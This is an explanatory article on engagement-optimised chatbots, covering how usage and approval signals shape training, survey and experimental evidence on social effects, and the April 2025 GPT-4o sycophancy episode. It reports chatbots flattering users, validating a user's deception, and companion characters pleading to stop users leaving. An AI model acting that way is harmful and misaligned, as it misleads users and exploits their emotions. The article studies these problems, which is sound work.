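# Engagement-optimised chatbots and their effects on social skills and tolerance of disagreement

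## What it means to optimise a chatbot for engagement

An engagement-optimised chatbot is a conversational AI system that its maker has trained, adjusted or chosen partly on the basis of how much people use it or like it. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies and is then trained further to produce replies people want. Makers of websites and phone apps have tuned their products to usage figures for two decades. Unlike a video feed, a chatbot responds to what the user has just confided, and it will say who it thinks is right in the user's quarrel with a sister. The question is what happens to people's dealings with one another when many of them also talk, often about those dealings, with a product tuned so that they like it and return.

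*Engagement* is how much people use a product, measured by time, messages, sessions or reactions. Different measures can give different results. Someone who sends a hundred messages every Sunday and none on other days is a heavy user by messages but a light one by days active. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, therefore uses two figures. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement over the week among people who engaged at least once. If one user is active on all seven days, a second on one day and a third never, breadth counted by day is 8 out of 21, or 38%. If the two active users sent 20 and 100 messages, depth is the average for those two, 60 messages.

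*Retention* is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. If 1,000 people try an app and 80 of them use it 30 days later, its day-30 retention is 8%. An *A/B test* compares versions of a product by giving each to a random group of users. Meta typically sent 10% of its traffic to a new model and 10% to the current one, then compared engagement after a week.

A *reward signal* is a score used in training to make higher-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT by giving it a prompt, rating its replies, and updating it toward the better-rated ones. The rating can depend on correctness, safety, and whether users pressed the thumbs-up button. Since nobody can rate every reply by hand, developers usually train a second model, a reward model, to predict the score.

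*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked ChatGPT in April 2025 whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". *Social sycophancy* is sycophancy about the user's actions, perspective and self-image. In an example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and the model attributed the deception to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

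Engagement optimisation is a way of building products that often goes together with sycophantic behaviour, but either can occur without the other. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) found that conversations became 3% shorter when they slowed a chatbot's replies by one second. A company can therefore raise engagement by buying faster computers, without making its chatbot more sycophantic.

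### Usage, approval and selection

People use "optimised for engagement" for three different practices: training on usage, training on approval, and selecting the version that users returned to.

The clearest case of using usage data directly comes from Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company collected 50 million partial conversations and automatically labelled the chatbot's replies by what the user did next. Depending on the labelling rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing, if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply, or only if both held. The company then trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This filtered the replies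 without changing the underlying chatbot, but it still changed the user's experience.

The team then tested different reward models on separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared them with users who had none. Scoring replies by whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%. Scoring them by whether the user would ask for another reply made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two raised retention by 30.3%. Retention can therefore rise substantially with little change in conversation length, so a company that says it isn't trying to increase time spent may still be trying to increase return visits.

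*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in its logs, a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who want a long chat may simply be more likely to express romantic interest. But a reward model trained on such logs to predict conversation length can't distinguish cause from correlation, so it would tend to give romantic replies a high score either way.

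Training on approval rewards a chatbot according to people's judgements of its replies, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a paid rater's choice between two replies, rather than users' behaviour. OpenAI did this when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Such feedback can make a chatbot more agreeable, since people tend to approve of agreement, but it doesn't necessarily make them use the product more. Irvine and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest their users could give, and conversations grew by 1.2%, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

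A maker can select for engagement by training several versions of a chatbot by any method and releasing the one whose test users came back most. The training need not include any usage data, but the effect could build up over many releases, much as it does in dog breeding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI engineers narrowed many candidates for the April 2025 update to a handful by testing intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released it. This is not a pure example of selection, because the update was also trained on thumbs-up data, so users' approval had already shaped the model before return rates helped OpenAI choose it.

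OpenAI's spokesperson defended tracking return rates by saying that a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is partly right, since people do return to useful things, such as a good dictionary. But a return counts the same whether the chatbot solved a user's problem or flattered them, so the company needs another measurement to tell these apart.

Meta's characters went through all three processes. Raters compared pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a model of their preferences supplied the main reward. The developers chose training examples partly by predicting whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They then compared each version with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. Nie and colleagues report gains for seven of the eight versions released to the public, the largest being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Although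 engagement was the declared goal, the developers found raw behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward and relied more on people's opinions of what is engaging. A rule against training on time spent would have left most of this process unchanged.

### Companions and assistants

A *companion chatbot* is a product built for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Replika or Character.AI. A *general-purpose assistant*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles many tasks, and people also bring it personal matters. Most people who use AI for personal matters use general-purpose assistants. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before starting an experiment. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction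 or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those users, 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used products designed for companionship.

American surveys from 2026 show a similar pattern, though their main figures look hard to reconcile. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half use chatbots. ChatGPT is used by 44% of adults, and Character.AI by 10% or fewer. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. About one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

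Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported that 27% of internet-using adults used language models for social, emotional or personal purposes. Much of the difference comes from the definition, which includes anyone who had used a language model within a six-month period for at least one of seven purposes. The most common was amusement, at 66% of the group. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with AI, and 20% had turned to it when lonely. These are roughly 9% and 5% of all internet-using adults, close to Pew's figures for emotional support and companionship. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI, but these figures cover use for any purpose, so they do not show which product people used to discuss their feelings or when they were lonely.

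Estimates of general use vary too. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports another Elon survey from that May, which found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, well above Pew's figure for using chatbots at all. Three months of growth can hardly explain the gap, so part of it probably comes from how the surveys recruited and questioned people. The Elon survey also found that 69% of adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people, though this is not evidence that the bonds are weakening.

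Assistants are also becoming more like companions. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for *relationship-seeking*, meaning that a chatbot shows personality, simulated feeling and signs of personal investment in the user. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. People can therefore find that their assistant behaves in some ways like a companion, even though they weren't looking for one. Research on companion apps may not apply to them, because people who download Replika have chosen an artificial friend and may differ from the much larger group who start with practical questions and later ask about their personal lives.

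### What studies can measure

Social skills and tolerance of disagreement are each too broad to measure all at once, so researchers have to study them one part at a time. *Tolerance of disagreement* is the willingness to hear opposing views, consider one's own fault and stay in a relationship despite conflict.

One part of social skill is willingness to repair a conflict, such as by apologising or changing one's behaviour. In experiments summarised by Stanford University, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a conflict with a chatbot, then asked how far they thought they were in the right and how likely they were to apologise or make amends. To test perspective-taking, the ability to see a situation as the other person sees it, researchers might ask participants to write the other side's account and have judges score it. Researchers can also study how much effort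 people expect from others. A chatbot answers at once and will stay on a subject for as long as the user likes, so they can ask regular users whether they have begun to find their friends slow or inattentive.

Time with people is easier to measure, through diaries or phone records. Skill is the hardest to measure because it shows in performance. An experimenter could have participants act out asking a flatmate for overdue rent, and have observers score them without knowing which chatbot each person used. A person may be willing to apologise but do it badly, or see friends less often but deal with them as well as ever, so evidence about one of these capacities is weak evidence about the others.

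In a *randomised trial*, treatments are assigned by chance, so the groups should differ only by luck at the start, and a later difference too large to be luck is an effect of the treatment. Kirk and colleagues assigned their 2,028 participants to versions of one model that ranged from warm and social to cold and formal, and had them talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later. Comparing the two trials separates the effect of repeated use, including any growing dependence, from that of one conversation. This control makes the trials somewhat artificial, since people do not normally use a chatbot on a researcher's timetable, and habits may take longer than a month to form.

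A/B tests are randomised trials, and technology companies run them constantly, on far more people than any university could recruit. In the tests Meta and Chai describe, the companies measured usage but did not ask users whether they had reconciled with family members after a conflict.

In a *longitudinal survey*, researchers question the same people several times without assigning them to different conditions. If loneliness in January predicts heavy chatbot use in June, but heavy use in January does not predict loneliness in June, then loneliness probably came first, but a divorce in December could have caused both. A survey taken once cannot even show the order of events. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,131 American users of Character.AI and found lower well-being among those who used it mainly for companionship.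 Using the chatbot may have made them unhappy, or they may have turned to it because they were already unhappy.

Most of this research relies on *self-report*, people's own answers about what they feel and do, and those answers depend heavily on the question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 participants who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship, although some of those conversations were role-play, in which a declaration of love may be part of the story.

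To compare results across different questionnaires, researchers often use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In a hypothetical study, people rate their willingness to apologise from 1 to 7 after talking to a chatbot. The average is 4.5 for those who used a neutral chatbot and 4.2 for those who used an agreeable one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. Dividing the difference between the averages, 0.3, by the standard deviation gives a d of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral group would score above the agreeable group's average, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference. If the agreeable group averaged 3.3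 instead, d would be 0.8, which is conventionally called large, and the share would be 79%.

Not every study reports d. Kirk and colleagues report differences in points on scales from 0 to 100, where a six-point difference is a d of 0.3 if the standard deviation is 20 but 0.2 if it is 30. Companies prefer to report relative gains. Chai's 30% rise in retention would mean three more people in every hundred if ten had stayed before, and six more if twenty had. An average can also hide how many people changed. A d of about 0.2 could come from everyone shifting slightly, or from one person in ten shifting by two full standard deviations while the other nine did not change.

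## Three views of what these chatbots do to social life

Researchers who know the same studies disagree about how chatbots affect the way people deal with one another. Some think agreeable chatbots weaken the skills people need to get along. Others think chatbots comfort people who have nobody to talk to, and make them more confident with other people. Sceptics think nobody has yet shown much harm, and point out that people have panicked about new media before. The camps overlap; the psychologist Paul Bloom has written both a defence of chatbot companions and a warning about them.

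### Agreeable chatbots weaken social capacities

*Social friction* is the disagreement, misunderstanding and effort that ordinary relationships involve. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defended it in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a two-page commentary that the journal *Science* published alongside Cheng's experiments on chatbots and personal conflicts. The case that Perry and others make runs roughly as follows:

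1. People learn to get along with others, and to judge their own conduct, largely through social friction.
2. An agreeable chatbot makes a person feel understood with almost no friction.
3. People who can get that feeling so cheaply will go through less friction with one another, and will have less patience for what remains.
4. So people who rely on agreeable chatbots will get worse at dealing with other people.

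Perry considers friction, such as pushback, criticism and misunderstandings, essential to moral growth and a sense of responsibility, according to TechCentral.ie. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. For example, if a woman cancels dinner an hour beforehand because she is tired, her annoyed friend can tell her that he had already cooked. A chatbot can respond only to what she types, which is probably that she was tired.

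The idea that people can learn from conflict is older than chatbots. Psychotherapists use the term "rupture and repair" for a client falling out with the therapist and then working through it with them, which can help the client a lot. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget thought children learn fairness partly by arguing with other children, who can't overrule them as a parent can.

Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, argues that loneliness, like hunger, is a useful signal because it is unpleasant. It pushes people to text a friend or turn up for brunch, and to ask what they have been doing to drive others away. Someone who no longer feels the pain has less reason to change. Bloom compares users of flattering chatbots to powerful people surrounded by yes-men, and gives the hypothetical example of a teenager who never learns to notice when a listener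 is bored, because his chatbot companion is never bored.

The second premise is that chatbots offer care and demand none in return. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding adviser who wrote on the subject for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, calls this "care without counter-needs". A friend who listens for an hour may later want the same in return, and may be in a bad mood at the time. Slachmuijlder thinks people learn negotiation and empathy from such demands, and she worries about the effect on friendships and societies when people lose the habit of staying in relationships with those who disagree with them.

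Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since the 1970s, also objects that chatbots provide "pretend empathy", because a chatbot has no stake in how the user's life goes. She makes this argument in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, a new preface to her 2015 book on conversation. She also thinks friction between people does some good, because people who have to accept how others differ from them become better at understanding people.

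Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which combines a claim about practice with a claim about expectations. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments in *Science*, is worried about practice. She began studying the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts, and she told Stanford University that AI "makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people". A student who sends a breakup text written by a chatbot finds the breakup easier but gets no practice in telling someone something painful.

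Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) argue in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* that chatbots will stop people from giving empathy as well as seeking it. Asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition, and the friend often responds with unwelcome advice, so people have good reason to ask a chatbot instead. If enough of them do, their friends will get fewer chances to console anyone. This could affect even people who have never used a chatbot, and a study comparing users with non-users would miss that effect.

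The claim about expectations is less settled, because Turkle makes it in two forms that seem to conflict. In an NPR interview summarised by MIT News, she said that artificial relationships could set unrealistic expectations for real ones. But in her preface she warns that people come to expect less of one another, and the summary of her book *Artificial Intimacy* on her website describes people who begin to think pretend empathy is enough. Both could happen, perhaps to different people. The two effects would look different in a survey, because people with raised standards should report more dissatisfaction with their friends, while people with lowered standards might report no problems.

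The argument is weakest where it assumes that talking to a chatbot replaces a difficult conversation with a person. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel might otherwise have told nobody, so the chatbot doesn't always replace such a conversation. Friction also doesn't always teach something useful. A man whose brother mocks him whenever he admits a mistake is probably learning not to admit mistakes. The first premise is plausible for friction between people who generally wish each other well, but much less plausible for contempt or bullying.

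### Chatbots help people, including with one another

Defenders say chatbots comfort people who have no one, let people rehearse social interactions, and make them feel secure enough to approach others. A person could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

The view of these chatbots as a comfort is the easiest of the three to defend. Bloom points out that there isn't enough money or manpower to provide every lonely person with a sympathetic listener. He is thinking of people who have outlived their friends, or whom blindness or dementia has cut off from company. They can't respond to loneliness by finding company, so they can't learn anything from the pain, and Bloom thinks relieving it is simply humane. This seems right, and it means his own warning applies only to people who could still call someone.

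Bloom had earlier made a broader case with the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Daryl Cameron and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. *In praise of empathic AI* argues that AI can express empathy without the biases of human empathy. People usually find it easier to sympathise with someone who resembles them, for example, and they also get tired. The paper argues that empathic AI could therefore improve people's welfare, though it acknowledges serious pitfalls. The psychologist Desmond Ong and his colleagues speak of an "AI advantage", which the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* illustrates with being able to text an AI at two in the morning.

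The disagreement between Inzlicht and Perry predates her commentary in *Science*. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) writes that he and his co-authors meant their paper more as a reply to critics of artificial empathy than as cheerleading, and he credits Perry with first making the critics' case. He and Bloom may since have moved closer to her view. The notes to a podcast episode, *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*, list a 2026 paper by the two of them and a third author, *Against frictionless AI*.

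The rehearsal view is that people can practise with a chatbot what they find hard to do with a person. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the writer Noorily, lists as one use a safe place for people with social anxiety or autism to practise conversation. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the example of a user preparing for a tough conversation with a boss, whom ChatGPT might help with practice scenarios or a pep talk.

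These two kinds of help could have different effects. A pep talk makes the user feel ready, but a practice scenario makes the user more skilled only if the simulated boss behaves somewhat like a real one and pushes back. Practising with a boss who agrees to a raise at the first request does little to prepare the user for one who says the budget is closed. Slachmuijlder criticises agreeable chatbots but recommends Discurso.ai, a tool that simulates negotiations and gives the user feedback.

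The most ambitious claim comes from attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. A toddler in a strange room will usually explore it if a trusted parent is there, and will run back to the parent when frightened. The parent is a *secure base* for exploring and a *safe haven* to return to for comfort. Adults form the same kind of attachment to partners and close friends.

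In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that people's relationships with companion chatbots are attachments in this sense. He finds evidence of four signs of attachment: users stay close to the chatbot, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw from it the confidence to do other things. The argument that chatbots improve social life depends on the last sign. If reliable comfort gives people the security to explore, and a companion chatbot provides that comfort, then its users should find it easier to approach other people.

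De Freitas calls the evidence for this step the most tentative of the four. He cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university, and a survey in which 18% of American teenagers said they used AI companions to practise social interactions. The survey shows that some teenagers use chatbots for practice, but not whether the practice works. The student study is more relevant, but feeling connected to a university is quite different from being able to talk to a roommate.

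The comparison also has a problem. A secure base is meant to help a person leave it, and a parent is normally pleased to see a shy child walk over to the other children. But a company that earns money from engagement loses some when a user goes out for the evening. De Freitas takes this problem seriously. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as a character pleading that it exists only for the user. He argues that such tactics exploit people's urge to care for anyone who seems distressed, and that some users may give the chatbot care they would otherwise have given to people. He wants makers to keep the steady availability and warmth but remove the simulated distress. The secure-base argument therefore supports chatbots redesigned in this way better than it supports several that people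 now use.

OpenAI makes a more modest case for ChatGPT, writing that it "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships" but that people may use it that way. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes "healthy engagement" from patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people. In its example reply to a user who says they would rather talk to AI than to real people, ChatGPT says that it is there to add to the good things people give, and that real people can surprise and challenge the user.

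This is a sensible aim, but the definition misses one kind of harm. A man who sees his friends every week, sleeps well and keeps his job would count as healthily engaged, even if a year of flattering advice had made him unable to admit he was wrong. Perry and Cheng worry about him at least as much as about the recluse.

### Harm is unproven

Sceptics first ask who uses chatbots for company. One answer is what psychologists call the *social compensation hypothesis*, that people with few human connections turn to other sources to make up for the lack. Zhang and colleagues found support for this among the Character.AI users they studied, as those with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as a motive for using chatbots. However, they found no evidence that network size was related to how intensively people used them. If lonely people choose chatbots, chatbot users will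 be lonelier than other people even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that a companion chatbot is used by half of them (100 people) and by a tenth of the other 800 (80 people). Of the 180 users, 100 are lonely, or 56%. Of the 820 non-users, 100 are lonely, or 12%. A survey would find loneliness more than four times as common among users, although the chatbot has not changed anyone. Now suppose the chatbot makes 20 of its lonely users no longer lonely. The figure for users falls to 44%, still far above 12%, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful. Selection can also hide harm. If sociable people were quicker to try a new assistant, its users might look well connected even while it was causing them to lose friends.

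The selection argument is a good reason to distrust one-off surveys of companion users, but it does not apply to randomised experiments like Cheng's. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longitudinal survey, reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, and that less contact with people accounts for the link. This finding is harder to dismiss than one from a one-off survey, but it does not rule out a common cause.

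Sceptics of the experiments argue that the effects are small and mostly self-reported. Someone who tells a researcher that she is unlikely to apologise may do it the next morning anyway. De Freitas, who is not sceptical about the benefits, points out that two of the strongest studies of whether chatbots worsen social skills or replace human company, a four-week randomised trial and a year-long panel, had no comparison group that used no AI. A trial without such a group can show that one kind of chatbot is worse than another, but not that people would be better off without any. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, used a better comparison for this purpose, giving some participants a companion chatbot and others word games.

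The remaining argument is historical. *Synthetic Images, Real Feelings* (Brennen, 2025) places today's worries about chatbots and children in a history that includes Socrates' complaint about writing and later fears about novels, radio, television and video games. According to Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, weak early studies usually seem to confirm such fears, and politicians write laws based on them before better research arrives. The article asks researchers to say in advance what findings would convince them that AI is or isn't a problem, and then to run studies with decent samples and nontrivial effects.

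That request is fair. The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of false alarms leaves out the alarms that were right. The article also states flatly that social media does not lead to poor mental health in young people, a stronger claim than some other sceptics would make. Holly Bear, a psychiatry researcher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children* (2026), calls the evidence on that link "mixed and largely correlational".

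Several researchers hold careful versions of the sceptical view. Inzlicht and Cameron, in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, call themselves cautious optimists and ask for a fair hearing of the evidence before anyone raises the alarm. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *Oxford researchers outline recommendations for studying the impact of artificial intelligence*, warn that research on AI and young people could get caught up in a new media panic. They want research questions that do not assume AI is a problem, and studies that can establish causes. Responding to the British government's plan to bar under-18s from romantic chatbots, Madeline Reinecke, a colleague of Bear's, said there is "no conclusive evidence" that the chatbots' risks exceed those 16-year-olds may already take. She still wants the government to restrict engagement-maximising features for under-16s, whether or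 not a chatbot is romantic.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle it. Turkle would object to a friendship in which one party can't care about the other, even if the user only benefited from it. People also disagree about what to do while the evidence is weak. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little scientific evidence so far of causal effects across the population, and Freethink would have legislators wait for better studies. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) also calls the evidence weak, but considers the risks high enough to justify precaution now.

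The rest of the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

1. Does training on users' approval make chatbots agreeable, and how agreeable? Perry's argument applies only to chatbots that push back much less than a friend would. If makers can remove the flattery cheaply, she has identified a fault in some products, and chatbots in general may be fine.
2. What did engagement-driven social media do to attention, habits and social behaviour, and how much of that carries over to a product that talks back? Freethink treats the alarm over social media as a mistake that people are about to repeat. Turkle calls social media the "gateway drug" to conversations with machines.
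3. When people talk through a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot, do they become less willing to consider their own fault and make amends? If so, does the change last until they next see the other person?
4. Does repeated use create dependence, meaning a desire for the chatbot that enjoyment or benefit doesn't match? People who have a secure base should be able to leave it easily.
5. Do the time and confidences that people give a chatbot come at the expense of other people? Much depends on what they would have done otherwise, which might be ringing a sister or lying awake.
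6. Do social skills weaken from lack of practice, or improve through rehearsal? Both could be true of different uses, such as having a chatbot write a breakup text and practising the conversation with it.
7. Are children and teenagers affected differently? They are still learning what an adult might only forget, but they may also have the most to gain from a safe place to practise.
8. Can design, users' own choices or law reduce the harms and keep the comfort? Bloom notes that users can already ask a chatbot for less flattery and more pushback. Whether many of them will is another matter.

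## How training on user approval makes chatbots agreeable

After its initial training on vast amounts of text, a language model can only continue whatever someone types. If a user asks a question, it may answer or write more questions. Developers turn the model into a chatbot in two further stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train it to imitate examples of good replies. In *reinforcement learning*, they let it write its own replies and use reward signals to favour some over others. OpenAI says the signals for ChatGPT include correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and adherence to the company's written rules of behaviour.

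None of this includes an instruction to flatter anyone, but flattery can still come in through the weights that developers give to the signals. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to walk out of his sister's birthday dinner after she teased him. A candid reply says that the teasing was unkind, but that he left her to explain his absence to twelve guests. A flattering reply says that he protected his boundaries and owes nobody an explanation. These scores are invented:

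| Reply | Main signal | Approval signal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight and the main signal carries the rest, the combined scores are:

candid = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.7 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two replies have equal scores when 0.7w = 0.2, so the flattering reply scores higher once approval carries more than about 29% of the weight. At 20%, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58, and training then makes replies like it more likely.

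The threshold depends on how well the main signal can tell the replies apart. If that signal gave the flattering reply 0.65 instead of 0.5, approval would need only about 9% of the weight to make that reply win. A wrong answer in arithmetic scores so low on the main signal that a little weight on approval won't make it win. But nobody can look up who was right at the birthday dinner. Approval should therefore have the most influence on personal advice, where there is often no correct answer.

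### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2023, Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, began tracking its usage with help from an audience-measurement company. Some of his colleagues at OpenAI asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

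That month's update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The version called HH did best in A/B tests and brought users back more often. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave it a "vibe check" and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, 25 April.

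OpenAI and the newspaper differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. This is hard to reconcile with the existence of a Slack channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so staff had only their impressions to weigh against favourable numbers. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had developed such a test in 2022.

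Users complained at once. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes, including the thumbs-up signal. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the invented example, the candid reply still wins when an approval signal has 15% of the weight. Adding a second 15% signal that favours the same replies brings the total to 30%, and the flattering reply wins, though testing either signal alone would have revealed no problem. OpenAI's explanation fits what Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI called it an early assessment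 and gave no figures for the weights, so outsiders can't check it.

User feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI also deserves some credit for withdrawing the update within days, admitting that releasing it was "the wrong call", and promising to let personality problems block future releases. Its published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and neither account suggests that anyone meant the model to flatter users. The accounts do show that OpenAI wanted people to come back, but they suggest that flattery was a side effect. The company had some warning of it from staff who disliked the model's tone, but it trusted its test results over them.

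The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI returned to a late-March version, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

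In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The goal is strong evidence of pressure to increase use, six months after OpenAI had seen what kind of behaviour its users' approval could select for. It is not evidence of a plan to flatter, because a company can also reach such a goal by attracting new users or by making its product better at tasks such as spreadsheets.

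### Companies that tuned openly for use or reactions

Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research wrote in 2023 that engagement is the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and they published a method that raised the company's day-30 retention by 30%. They trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million examples of users' behaviour. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only five. A company with many users therefore has an advantage in keeping them, because their conversations supply the training data. Chai's chatbot was tiny by today's standards. The team also did not measure sycophancy, so the paper shows that Chai intended to retain users but not that flattery was what kept them.

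Meta trained on a signal of user approval that it chose partly because the signal correlated with retention. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team looked for signals that were plentiful, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction, which they measured by retention. When the share of replies given a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up reactions went with 5% higher odds.

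The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was zero, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. Hearts are so rare that the larger gain amounts to about 28 extra per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

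The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not test whether the new versions agreed more with users, so these results are evidence about cheerfulness and not strictly about sycophancy. But their reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Such a signal does not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user who is wrong, so preventing that depends entirely on the other signals.

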